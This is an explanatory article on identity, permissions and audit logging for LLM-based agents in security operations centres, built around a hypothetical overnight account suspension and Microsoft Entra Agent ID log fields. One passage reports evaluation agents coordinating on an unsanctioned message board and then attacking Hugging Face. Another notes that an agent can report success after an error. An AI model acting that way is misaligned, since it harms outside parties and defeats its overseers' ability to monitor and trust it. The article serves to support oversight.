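# Accountability and audit trails for automated security agents that act under their own identity

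## How a security operations centre works and what automated agents do there

A security agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that investigates signs of attack on an organisation's computers and chooses or takes actions with limited human direction. Such agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the role of a SOC as limiting the damage from attacks that get past preventive controls.

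Until recently, people took every consequential action in a SOC, either directly or through scripts they had written line by line. Many automated agents now have their own accounts, so when an agent closes a case or locks an employee out, the log shows the agent's account rather than a person's. Somebody may still have to explain the action to the employee, a manager or a regulator, and that explanation has to start from the records left by the agent and the systems around it.

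### Accounts, permissions and logs

An account is an entry in a computer system that represents one user, human or otherwise. A credential is what the user presents to prove a right to the account, such as a password, a code from a phone or, for software, a cryptographic key. A permission is a rule about what the account may do, such as read mail or suspend other accounts. None of these identifies the person at the keyboard, so a thief with an employee's password gets the employee's permissions, and the systems record the thief's actions under the employee's name.

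A log is a list of events that a system writes as they happen, recording the time, the account, the action, the network address it came from and whether it succeeded. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which someone else can reconstruct what happened, what acted, under whose authority and with what result. A log line showing when an account was suspended belongs in an audit trail, but it doesn't show why the account was suspended or under whose authority.

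### The path of one alert

Hubbard (2026), in *The Augmented Analyst*, reduces the work of every SOC to five jobs: collect data, detect threats, triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to real threats. In a hypothetical example, an employee in a company's finance department fails to sign in a few times, then enters the right password, from a country where that account has no earlier sign-ins.

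The sign-in service logs the event, and a copy goes to the central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management). According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide for practitioners, the SIEM gathers records from across the network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules to them. Much of the work is tedious. One source labels a field "src_ip" and another labels the same thing "sourceAddress", clocks run in different time zones, and a company that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers can miss events on the other two. This work matters for accountability because an analyst or an agent can weigh only the evidence that the company has arranged to collect.

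In the finance case, a rule matches and the SIEM raises an alert. Alerts also come from endpoint detection and response (EDR), monitoring software on individual laptops and servers, and from employees who report something odd. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners on behalf of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. When asked what prompts their teams to act, 86% named endpoint alerts, 78% automated SIEM alerts and 77% reports from users.

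An alert means only that something matched a rule. An alert raised when there is no attack is a false positive, and an attack that raises no alert is a false negative. The Australian Signals Directorate considers too many false positives the more common problem, because teams prefer to collect too much. The result is "alert fatigue", in which tired staff miss real incidents or respond to them late. It is hard to establish how severe the problem is. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey finding that teams never investigate or validate 55% of their alerts, but the survey comes from Dropzone AI, which sells AI for this problem.

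The finance alert now enters the case queue, the shared list where every open case has an owner, a status and eventually a verdict. The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert shows a real attack or a false alarm, and how urgent it is. Triage traditionally falls to tier 1 analysts, whom *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes as often junior. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), tier 1 either closes an alert or escalates it. For the finance alert, a tier 1 analyst would check whether the laptop is familiar and whether the employee also passed a second login check, and might phone the employee.

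If doubt remains, the case goes to tier 2, which investigates what the account did after the sign-in, such as whether it downloaded files, set up mail forwarding or touched a payment. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) assigns forensics and threat hunting to tier 3. Some centres count their managers as a fourth tier. Not every SOC separates these tiers, but the division is common enough that vendors use it to describe their agents, usually as doing tier 1 work.

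Once the team believes the attack is real, it moves to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating a machine from the network or suspending an account. The team then repairs the damage by, for instance, issuing a new password or restoring access. Finally, someone closes the case with a verdict and a reason. In a SOC staffed by people, the queue normally records the name of the person who took each step, such as the analyst who picked up the case, escalated it or isolated the machine.

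### Playbooks and agents

SOC teams were automating responses before language models existed. Their SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of actions for a specific kind of event. The Australian Signals Directorate gives quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as examples of these actions. For the finance alert, a playbook might suspend any account that can approve payments and signs in from a new country after failed attempts, then open a case.

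Playbooks can also cause mistakes. The same guide warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary user behaviour for an incident and isolate the user. A reviewer can explain such a mistake fairly easily, because a person wrote the rule before the event and, ideally, another person approved it. The reviewer can read the rule, check the inputs against it and see why it fired. The rule will also fire again if it is given the same inputs.

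The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published in 2026, defines agentic AI as systems that can independently plan, decide and take actions towards a goal, where people set the goals, constraints and permissions. In triage, an agent reads the alert, forms a guess and queries a tool for evidence, then keeps revising the guess and querying again until it settles on a verdict. In the test environment in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, for example, each system starts from a single alert and searches a live SIEM for supporting records before it decides.

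*CORTEX* (2025) describes a design that splits the loop among several agents. One routes the alert to the relevant workflows. Others query the SIEM, the identity system and the inventory of machines. A final agent cross-checks their results and issues a report. The design is deliberately cautious, so if any one workflow escalates, the overall verdict is that the alert needs action. The evidence-gathering agents follow "calibrated playbooks", so the distinction between playbook and agent is less clear than vendors' marketing suggests. Many real products will use fixed rules at some points and model judgement at others, and a reviewer needs to know which part produced the decision.

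*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a small experiment that compared fixed rules with an agent built on a small language model. Each had to escalate or close the same six synthetic alerts. Neither raised a false alarm. The rules caught 75% of the real attacks and the agent caught all of them, and simulated triage took 7.5 minutes with the rules and 6 with the agent. With six alerts, 75% can only mean three attacks out of four, so the agent's advantage in accuracy rests on one alert, which is too little to show that agents triage better. The more useful result is that the agent attached a written rationale to each decision, for instance that an odd-looking request came from the company's own software-building system and showed no malicious indicators.

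An agent's written rationale is easier to read than a rule file, but it is a weaker explanation because the agent forms its reasoning during the investigation and nobody approves it in advance. That reasoning depends on which records the agent fetched, what instructions it had and which version of the model was running. A second run on the same alert may fetch different records and reach a different conclusion. The model also writes the account of its own reasoning. To explain a decision afterwards, a reviewer therefore needs the evidence the agent had at the time as well as its rationale.

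### Reading, changing a case, changing a live system

The damage a wrong decision can do depends mostly on the permissions of the agent's account, which can usefully be divided into three levels.

At the lowest level, the agent only reads. It can search logs, look up an employee's recent sign-ins and recommend a verdict, but a person takes any action that follows. The agent in the six-alert experiment had a similar restriction: it could take only read-only actions, and every decision was logged. An agent that reads mail can still leak it, but a wrong conclusion changes nothing until a person acts on it.

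At the next level up, the agent changes case records. Microsoft's documentation describes one example, the Security Alert Triage Agent, which starts by itself when a supported alert appears, assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can filter for its work. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds a real threat. Its listed permissions allow it to read security data and manage alerts ("Alerts (manage)"), with access to mail content added for phishing cases. They don't allow it to lock anyone out. The dangerous error is closing a real alert by mistake, because the intruder can then carry on while the queue shows a resolved case that no analyst has reason to open.

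At the highest level, the agent changes a live system by suspending an account, isolating a laptop or blocking an address, so a mistake affects someone immediately. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Suspending an account is only partly reversible, because an administrator can restore access in seconds but cannot undo consequences such as a missed payment deadline.

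The same model can work at any of the three levels. Adding one permission lets an agent that recommends suspensions carry them out, even if its reasoning stays the same. The decision to grant that permission matters at least as much as any single verdict the agent later reaches.

### How widely organisations use agents

Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools in the SOC, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use them informally, which can mean just that an analyst consults a chatbot. These are the best figures from a source that does not sell security products, but they cover AI in general, not just automated agents.

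The figures for agents specifically come from vendors and are inconsistent. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports an October survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, in which 25% of security teams actively use agentic AI, 20% are running a closed pilot, 35% are looking at adoption within two years and 20% have no plans. In the Dropzone AI survey that Kelly reports in November, 39% use AI for autonomous investigations. But Dropzone AI (2026) also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that stand-alone SOC agents have reached only 1% to 5% of their market, compared with 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing security tools.

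Much of the variation probably comes from how each survey defined an agent. A quarter of teams is a fair working figure for late 2026. The share that lets an agent change live systems unprompted must be smaller, though none of these surveys measured it. Palmer reports that Flashpoint's respondents with agents in use or on trial had them look up information and rank alerts, but also block addresses and update blacklists. Many remained wary of giving an agent more authority than that, and one said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow".

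### The suspension at 02:14

Suppose the finance employee's company has allowed an agent to suspend accounts. The alert arrives at night, head-office time, when no analyst is watching the queue. The agent reads the account's history and finds several failed login attempts, then a successful one, from a hotel network in a country new to the account. It concludes that someone has stolen the password. At 02:14 it suspends the account and writes a short summary in the case. The log entry for the suspension contains the time, the action, the employee's account and the agent's account.

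The employee had flown out the evening before and mistyped the password a few times. The trip was recorded in the company's travel-booking system, which does not send its records to the SIEM. The locked-out employee cannot approve a payment due that morning. An analyst restores the account after a phone call, and the employee's manager asks what happened.

The manager is asking what acted, on whose authority and on what evidence. The log gives the name of an account, which a particular model was using with particular instructions. How reliably the name identifies that model and those instructions depends on the kind of identity the company gave the agent. Somebody granted the permission to suspend, perhaps months earlier, but nobody approved this suspension. The agent had data on the failed attempts and the foreign network, but not on the booking.

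The error may lie with the person who wrote the detection rule, the people who never connected the travel system, the manager who let the agent act alone at night, or in the agent's own inference. It is also possible that nobody erred, since a careful analyst with the same records at the same hour might have suspended the account too. In either case, there is still the question of who must answer to the employee and to the supplier still waiting for the money.

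## What it means for a security agent to have its own identity

An agent identity is an account or credential that belongs to one agent and that systems use to authorise and log that agent's actions. Many agents don't have one. They share an account with other programs, use a person's login, or run inside a product that shows no account for them. The log of the 02:14 suspension contains an account name, and anyone trying to find out who is accountable for the lockout has to start there. How much they can learn from it depends on what the company gave the agent to sign in with.

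An account counts as an agent identity if only one agent uses it. It can be a service account, which is made for software rather than for a person, or an ordinary user account that an administrator creates for that agent.

### One suspension under five arrangements

The table shows how the log entry for the suspension might look under each arrangement. In this hypothetical company, `soc.manager` is the account of the person who runs the SOC and set up the agent, and `soc-agent-07` is the agent's account.

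| Arrangement | Log entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | `02:14 suspend finance.employee by svc-automation` | Which of the programs on that account acted |
| Borrowed human account | `02:14 suspend finance.employee by soc.manager` | Whether the manager or the agent acted |
| Delegated access | `02:14 suspend finance.employee by soc-agent-07 for soc.manager` | Whether the manager asked for this suspension |
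| No visible identity | `02:14 suspend finance.employee by security-platform` | Whether an agent acted at all |
| Agent's own identity | `02:14 suspend finance.employee by soc-agent-07` | Who put the agent to work |

Teams tend to start with a shared service account because it is quick. Okta, which sells identity software, describes the usual set-up in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026). A team gives the agent a service account or a shared API key (a secret string that a program presents instead of a password), stores the credential in a configuration file and ships the project. Suppose the agent uses an account called `svc-automation`, which the company's old playbooks and a nightly clean-up script also use. A log entry that names only the account could have come from any of them. An investigator might still tell them apart by network address, or by comparing the time of the entry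 with each program's own records, but that takes work and may fail.

The key doesn't show who used it, because anyone who holds it can use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this point in its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, and Microsoft reports that it already sees abuse of shared secrets in agent contexts. The company also can't stop the agent by changing the shared credential without cutting off the playbooks and the script.

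The entry logged under a borrowed human account is false. NIST says that giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become common, and warns in the same post that an agent running commands as its user undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that the party behind an action cannot credibly deny it. The log attributes the 02:14 suspension to the manager, who was asleep. The manager could also suspend someone out of spite next month and blame the agent, and the log would be equally consistent with that story.

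If an agent has no visible identity, it works inside a larger product, and the log shows only the product or a generic system account. Someone reviewing the log then can't tell whether a fixed playbook or a language model made the decision.

An agent with its own identity appears in the log under its own name. The company can give it fewer permissions than any member of staff has, and can disable it without locking anyone else out. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) lists as a core principle that companies must model agents as distinct identities with their own lifecycle, governance and accountability. However, the log entry no longer includes the manager's name, as it would with delegated access.

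### How one token can name a person and an agent

Under delegated access, an agent acts on behalf of a named person, within rights derived from that person. The system that receives the agent's requests needs a way to identify both. Delegated access is usually based on OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on somebody's behalf without having that person's password. An authorisation server issues a token, typically a short, digitally signed document, and the program sends it with each request. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 8693, an OAuth extension that covers exchanging one token for another.

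Suppose the SOC manager is at work and asks the agent to look into the finance account. The manager signs in and receives a token. The agent sends that token to the authorisation server as the "subject token", together with a token of its own as the "actor token". The server checks both and applies the company's rules on which agents may act for whom. If the request passes, the server issues a new token that contains two names:

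```
{
  "sub": "soc.manager",
  "act": { "sub": "soc-agent-07" }
}
```

The outer `sub` field identifies the subject, the person whose rights the agent is using, and the `act` field identifies the actor, here the agent. When the agent searches the employee's sign-ins, the log system can read both names from the token and record them. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the next exchange can nest one `act` inside another, so the token carries the whole chain. The standard treats earlier actors in the chain as information only, and the receiving system should decide on access from the person and the current actor. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* reports that Uber carries the chain from the person through to the tool with a fresh exchange at every hop, but that most companies will never have the engineering organisation this took.

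A company can follow the standard and still have logs that don't identify the agent. The actor token is optional, and without it the server may issue a token that names only the manager, which the standard calls impersonation. The log then looks the same as if the agent had used a borrowed human account. The receiving system also has to log the `act` field, because the subject field alone doesn't identify the agent. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry standards body, told NIST that people expect finer-grained results from identity infrastructure than it currently delivers.

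Okta tried the approach on a SOC case in its own lab. An analyst signed in with a second login check and told an agent, through a chat window, to investigate a server. Through a token exchange, the agent received a token that listed the analyst in the `sub` field and the agent in a field Okta calls `cid`. Okta's access system checked the token against company policy and issued a certificate for that session alone. The agent then connected through a gateway that was the only route to the server. All this took 37 seconds. The agent's first command revealed a reverse shell, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. The log holds seven linked events for the session, and the analyst's user ID appears throughout. The test shows that such a record is possible, but it covered only one session, which Okta ran on its own products. Okta argues that each boundary between separate products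 adds another chance of losing the person's identity.

According to the article's account of the exchange, "the human had to be there for this token to exist," but no human was there at 02:14. The company could make the agent wait for one, but that would defeat the purpose of running it at night. Or the agent could rely on a standing consent that the manager gave weeks before. The log entry would then show `soc-agent-07 for soc.manager`, which is accurate if "for" means "with rights derived from". Someone reading the log the next morning could easily take it to mean "at the request of".

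### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

Organisations keep their accounts and permissions in Microsoft Entra ID, and Entra Agent ID extends that service to AI agents. Entra Agent ID splits what people loosely call "the agent" into separate objects, so anyone reading the logs has to know which object a record refers to.

A blueprint is a template that can be used to make several agents. Each agent made from it has its own account, called an agent identity. Some agents also have a second account, called an agent's user account, which lets them act as a user. No human uses this second account, so it differs from a human account that an agent borrows.

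Microsoft's logging guide explains that Entra files the activity of these objects under older categories. The creation of an agent identity, for example, appears as "Add service principal", a service principal being the account that represents an application inside one organisation. The creation of an agent's user account appears as "Add user", just as it would for a new employee. The field that separates agents from everything else is `agentType`:

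| Value of `agentType` | What it marks |
|---|---|
| `agenticApp` | A blueprint |
| `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` | The service principal that represents a blueprint |
| `agenticAppInstance` | An agent identity |
| `agentIDuser` | An agent's user account |
| `notAgentic` | A standard user, application or service principal |

A second field, `blueprintId`, identifies the agent's blueprint, or template. If a bad setting in the blueprint caused the 02:14 suspension, an investigator could use this field to find every other agent with the same setting.

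A script that fetches records through Microsoft's API receives the values `agentIDuser` and `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` only if it sends a particular header with the request. Microsoft's FAQ states that audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other types by default, and advises administrators to look up each object's ID to find its type. However, the logging guide presents `agentType` as a change to the log format, so the FAQ probably describes the earlier format. An investigator would be wise to check for the field and look up the object's ID where the field is missing.

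A blueprint can pass permissions to its agents automatically. Under one setting, according to Microsoft's management guide, this includes scopes that an administrator adds to the blueprint later. An investigator trying to find out who gave `soc-agent-07` a permission could therefore miss a grant made to the blueprint if they look only at the agent's own entry.

Microsoft also limits the permissions an agent can receive. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series on the blog of the security company Red Canary, Graeber notes that administrators can't grant agents most of the dangerous permissions, including `User.ReadWrite.All`, a very broad right over user accounts. A company that wanted its agent to suspend people through Entra would need a narrower permission or would have to route the action through another product. If it used another product, that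 product's log would matter as much as Entra's.

Each agent identity can have owners and sponsors. The owner administers it, and the sponsor answers for its purpose and continued use. Either can disable the agent, so a sponsor who receives a complaint about `soc-agent-07` could stop it without affecting anything else. An administrator can also disable a whole blueprint or block every agent in the organisation. Microsoft cautions against blocking every agent because it may push teams towards ordinary application accounts, which are less transparent.

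When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra reassigns the sponsorship to that person's manager. This avoids "orphaned agents", the term that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners uses for agents with no clear owner, according to Enterprise Security Tech. The manager may not know about the agent, although an administrator can set up automatic emails about the change. Deleting an agent identity doesn't delete its user account, which stays in the directory until someone removes it by hand. The account can't sign in, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled.

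#### An email on someone's behalf

Graeber had to combine three log records to interpret one delegated action. In this staged case from May 2026, an agent called Agent001 sent an outside company an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" on behalf of a user called Matt. The mail system's record contained the agent's ID and Matt's address, but the network address in it belonged to Microsoft and didn't show where the request came from. Graeber matched that record with one from the programming interface to find the true network address, and then with a sign-in record to find the agent's name.

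None of the three has a field showing that the agent was acting for a person, so Graeber inferred it from two values in the sign-in record. The `agentType` was `agenticAppInstance`, which means the program signing in was an agent, and the `agentSubjectType` was `notAgentic`, which means the account it was signing in for was not an agent's. If the agent had used its own user account, the `agentSubjectType` would have been `agentIDuser`. If it had worked without any user, the sign-in would have appeared in a different log.

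At 15:06, Matt consented to let agents from this blueprint act for him, and the email went out at 15:27. The sign-in record from the minute before the email marks the event as non-interactive and the second login check as "previously satisfied", so Matt did not need to log in again. The agent could do only what both its own permissions and Matt's role allowed. The records trace those rights back to his consent, but nothing in them shows that he asked for this email. An agent working at night on a manager's standing consent could act months after the manager gave it.

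#### Which agent, exactly

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at an IETF meeting in San Francisco discussed a related problem. People who write identity standards have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. Entra distinguishes the two through the blueprint and the agent identity.

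An agent identity is an account, and the account keeps its name if the company replaces the model behind it or rewrites its instructions. Neither `agentType` nor `blueprintId` would show the change, so the audit trail has to record the model and instructions separately. Subagents can also be hidden behind one identity. In a design like CORTEX, several agents gather evidence and another issues the verdict. If they all shared an identity, the log would not distinguish between them, much as it doesn't distinguish between unrelated programs that share a service account.

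### How Microsoft's own security agents sign in

Entra lets an agent have its own identity, but not all of Microsoft's security products use this arrangement. In the set-up wizard for the Security Alert Triage Agent, which closes false alarms on its own, the administrator can either create a new agent identity, which Microsoft recommends, or connect an existing user account. An agent connected to a user account inherits all of that account's permissions.

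Microsoft advises administrators who choose an existing account for the agent to use a dedicated one, with minimal permissions and a recognisable display name. The agent then has its own identity in practice, although the account is not technically an agent identity. If an administrator connects a colleague's everyday account instead, the agent runs on a borrowed human account, and the queue would show that colleague taking on alerts at all hours. The agent also stops working when the account's authentication expires. Administrators can change the agent's identity after set-up, so anyone reviewing an old case needs to know which identity the agent had at the time.

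*Operational Notes on Microsoft Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR*, a practitioner's post on Microsoft's community forum, reports that the triage agent had a user account whose name began with "SecurityCopilotAgentUser", followed by a long string of characters. The alert history listed the assignee as "Phishing Triage Agent (Security Copilot)", the product's earlier name, so a search for only the current name would have missed the agent.

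The same post covers two other agents that left fewer traces. The Threat Hunting Agent, which answers analysts' questions by writing and running searches, had its own account, but the practitioner saw no activity from that account while the agent ran. Giving an agent an identity evidently doesn't guarantee that its work will appear under that identity. The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which Microsoft turns on automatically, runs continuously. It used no agent account, and its alerts listed "Security Copilot" as their source.

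These are one person's observations, partly of preview versions, and Microsoft may have changed the details since. The detection agent's missing account matters less than it would for an agent that suspends people, because the practitioner describes the detection agent as raising alerts for others to deal with. If Microsoft let it contain attacks, the 02:14 entry would look like the one in the table with no visible identity.

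### The argument for separate identities

The case for giving every agent its own identity has a simple structure:

1. To hold anyone to account for an action, a reviewer has to be able to tell which actor performed it.
2. When several actors use one credential, systems record all of them under one name.
3. So each agent needs a credential of its own.

The first premise holds for explanation, which the finance employee's manager wants, but less well for compensation. The company could apologise and pay the supplier's late fee without finding out which of its programs suspended the account. Without knowing that, however, it couldn't say with any confidence that the same thing won't happen tomorrow.

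The second premise is true of the account name but slightly too strong for the record as a whole. Investigators can sometimes use network addresses, session numbers and the programs' own logs to distinguish actors recorded under the same name. Graeber recovered a good deal by matching identifiers across three logs, but that worked because Entra had already given the agent its own ID. An investigator who has only the name `svc-automation` has much less information, and may have to do this work during an attack.

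The strict requirement is that records distinguish the agent from other actors. A separate credential is the most direct way to do this. Delegated access also requires the agent to have its own identity if the token is to name both the agent, as the actor, and the person it acts for.

In NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project to test existing identity standards on agents inside organisations. One of their three possible use cases is agents that analyse security information and then take or recommend action. They consider this an elevated risk because the data is so sensitive. They want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, logs to link each action to the non-human identity behind it, and delegation to link agents to specific users.

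In the paper, a draft released for public comment, Booth and colleagues leave the hard points as questions: which metadata an agent's identity must include, whether that metadata should be fixed or change with the task, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. The August post, which draws on the replies, goes further and calls for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". It also announces a sequel on the principles of durable identity design, which NIST published in October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three colleagues.

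#### The person behind the agent

Okta objects that a separate identity can hide the person who gave the order. If an analyst tells an agent to search a server, a log that shows only the agent omits the most useful name, the analyst's. Okta wants every record to name both the human and the agent. The early IETF draft *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), written by individuals and not adopted by the IETF as a standard, likewise says that existing identity systems provide no "durable representation of the human who authorized an agent". Industry commenters have also called on NIST to support a cryptographic link between an agent and the human who granted its authority, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

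The point is sound for any agent that works on request, although Okta sells the product that would supply the pair. It fits the 02:14 case poorly, because an alert started the agent and nobody gave an order. If every record had to name a human, people would enter whoever was convenient, most likely the SOC manager, and the log would create the same false impression as a borrowed human account. NIST's wording suits this case better, since it allows the agent's identity to be bound to a system as well as to a user. For an unattended agent, the useful human names are those of the sponsor and the people who granted its permissions. Those names belong in the agent's identity record rather than in the log entry for each action.

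Flanagan is also wary of identifying the person to every service. A service can often verify that an agent has the authority to act without knowing who granted it, and identifiers that follow a person from service to service make it easier to piece together what that person is doing. This is less of a concern inside a SOC, where the employer already logs its analysts' sign-ins, than when an agent sends an analyst's name to outside services.

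#### A name that cannot answer

The other objection is that `soc-agent-07` is only a name. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, and a directory account can't bear a duty. It can't apologise to the finance employee, face a disciplinary hearing or pay the late fee. The model behind it can produce an explanation on request, but someone else has to judge that explanation and act on it.

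This is right, and it limits what follows from the first premise. Distinguishing the actors is necessary for accountability but does not by itself make anyone accountable. In a careless organisation, a separate identity might even make matters worse. A log entry from `svc-automation` is so obviously incomplete that someone will ask who was behind it, but an entry from `soc-agent-07` looks complete, so people may not investigate further.

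The usefulness of the agent's name therefore depends on the records the company has attached to it. The finance employee's manager should be able to use them to trace `soc-agent-07` to the person who granted the permission to suspend and to whoever was the sponsor that night. Sponsorship may have been automatically reassigned since 02:14, so the company has to keep the history of these records as well as their current values.

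## What the audit trail should record

The staff who were asleep during the 02:14 suspension can answer a manager's questions about it only from records, so a company deciding what to log should start from what somebody will later need to know. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) lists five questions: who the agent is, what it may do right now, why a particular action was allowed, what the agent took in before acting, and whether the company can stop it and reconstruct events. These questions determine most of the fields, but the log for an agent that can lock people out needs a few more.

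### From questions to fields

The agent's identity distinguishes it from people and other software, but it identifies only an account, not what determined the agent's behaviour. The audit trail should therefore also record which versions of the model, its instructions (the prompt), its memory, and the policy that permits or blocks the agent's actions were in use that night. If the company rewrites the prompt a week after the lockout without having logged the old version, it can't tell whether the fault was in the prompt or whether the rewrite fixed it.

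The audit trail should record the agent's memory, which is easy to overlook. An analyst who corrects the verdict of Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent on a reported email can save the correction as a "lesson", which the agent later applies to similar emails. The same model with the same prompt could therefore give two near-identical emails different verdicts a week apart.

To establish the agent's authority, an investigator needs its role and its effective permissions, meaning what the account could do when it acted, after combining all grants and restrictions. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance describes how these permissions drift. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role, the job expands to include fixing problems, and someone adds write access without reconsidering the role. Unless the record preserves the permissions in effect when the agent acted, an investigator can't tell whether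 the agent exceeded its authority or the company granted it too much.

The record should name any person the agent was acting for. If there was none, the record should state this, because an empty field could also mean that the system lost the name.

The audit trail should also record any approval or override, with the name of the person and the time. Goli wants a policy layer outside the model to make each authorisation decision and record it with the policy version and the inputs. Otherwise, the only evidence that the agent had permission may be a claim in the model's own output.

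The trigger is whatever started the run, here an alert from a specific version of a rule. Without a record of it, an investigator can't tell whether a person requested the run or a badly written rule started it.

The evidence field lists what the agent looked up, when, and what came back, including searches that failed or found nothing. In the finance case, it would show that the agent never saw the travel booking. Without this field, an investigator would know the verdict but not whether the agent overlooked the booking or had no access to it. What the agent read also matters because outside text can steer a model. Goli cites an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the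 attack. A log of only the agents' actions would not have shown what they were telling one another.

The audit trail should record each tool call (the agent's request to another program), its parameters and its result. The parameters show whether the agent asked to suspend one account or a whole group, and for how long. The result should come from the system that handled the request, because an agent can receive an error and still write "account suspended" in the case. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit component that writes one entry before each action and others afterwards or on error, so the first entry survives if the agent crashes halfway.

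The reversal entry records who later undid the action, when and why. It shows how long the employee was locked out. It is also often the only sign in the records that a decision was wrong, so a company that doesn't link reversals to the original actions can't count its agent's mistakes.

Finally, each entry needs a timestamp with a time zone and also a correlation ID, which every system involved copies into its own entries for the same piece of work. Timestamps give the order of events, but if the agent was handling six alerts at 02:14, they won't show which search belonged to which suspension.

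### The 02:14 record, full and thin

An illustrative full record for the suspension could look like this:

```
CORRELATION ID       run-7f3c (copied into every linked entry)

WHAT ACTED
Agent identity       soc-agent-07
Model                example-model 4.1
Prompt               v12
Policy               night-containment v3
Memory               snapshot 212

AUTHORITY
Role                 account-containment
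Permissions in force read sign-in logs; suspend any staff account
Granted by           soc.manager, 3 March 2026
Acting for           nobody; started by an alert
Approval             not required under night-containment v3
Override             none

TRIGGER
Alert                SIEM 88213, rule "failures, then new country" v6
Raised               17 Nov 2026, 02:11:40 UTC

EVIDENCE READ
02:12:05 UTC         sign-in history: 4 failures, then 1 success,
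                     country new to account (5 record IDs attached)
02:12:31 UTC         owner of the network address: a hotel
Sources connected    SIEM; network-address lookup

For each action, the audit trail should record the tool call, its parameters, the time of the request, the result, and the agent's stated reason. For example, an entry might show that at 02:14:08 UTC an agent requested `suspend_account` for the user `finance.employee`, with parameters to end the user's sessions and keep the account suspended until a person restored it. The entry would give the stated reason, "Password probably stolen", and show that the request succeeded, citing event 5530917, which the identity system recorded at 02:14:09 UTC.

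REVERSAL (separate entry, added later)
Restored by          soc.analyst, 08:47 UTC
Reason               employee confirmed by phone; travelling for work
```

Many systems would keep only something like this:

```
02:14 soc-agent-07 disabled finance.employee
```

| Question | Thin record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Which account acted? | `soc-agent-07` | `soc-agent-07` |
| Which model and prompt was it using? | No answer | Model 4.1, prompt v12 |
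| What set it off? | No answer | Alert 88213, from version 6 of a named rule |
| Who gave it the power to suspend people? | No answer | The SOC manager, in March |
| Did anyone approve this suspension? | No answer | No, and the policy didn't require it |
| What did it know? | No answer | Five sign-ins and the owner of a network address |
| Could it have known about the trip? | No answer | No, because nobody had connected the travel system |
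| How long did the lockout last? | No answer | 6 hours 33 minutes |

The thin record is accurate, but an investigator can answer only one question from it. A patient investigator could recover some of the missing information by searching the SIEM for alerts shortly before 02:14 and asking the manager about permissions. The prompt and the memory are harder to recover because the company may have overwritten both by the time anyone asks.

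Even the full record doesn't settle why the agent acted, because the model generated the stated reason, "Password probably stolen", and that text may not reflect what drove the decision. An investigator can, however, compare the stated reason with the evidence listed above it.

### Three published lists

Microsoft's July guidance lists the fields that agent logs should capture. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities sets out ten principles for managing agents, including one on auditability (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, is older and covers computer systems in general. Its control on the content of audit records, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires each record to include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome,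 and the identity of any individuals or objects associated with it.

| Field | Microsoft | Bengio and colleagues | NIST AU-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Yes | Under a separate identity principle | Yes |
| Role and effective permissions | Yes | Authorisation, under the identity principle | No |
| Person acted for | Yes, if any | Under the identity principle | If associated with the event |
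| Trigger | No | As one of the inputs | No |
| Evidence read | Resource accessed | Yes, and how it influenced the decision | Objects involved |
| Versions of model, prompt, policy and memory | No | No | No |
| Tool call and parameters | Action taken | Yes | Type of event |
| Approval or override | No | No | No |
| Result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversal | No | No | No |
| Timestamps | Yes | No | Yes |
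| Correlation ID | Yes | Asks for coherent trails across agents | No |

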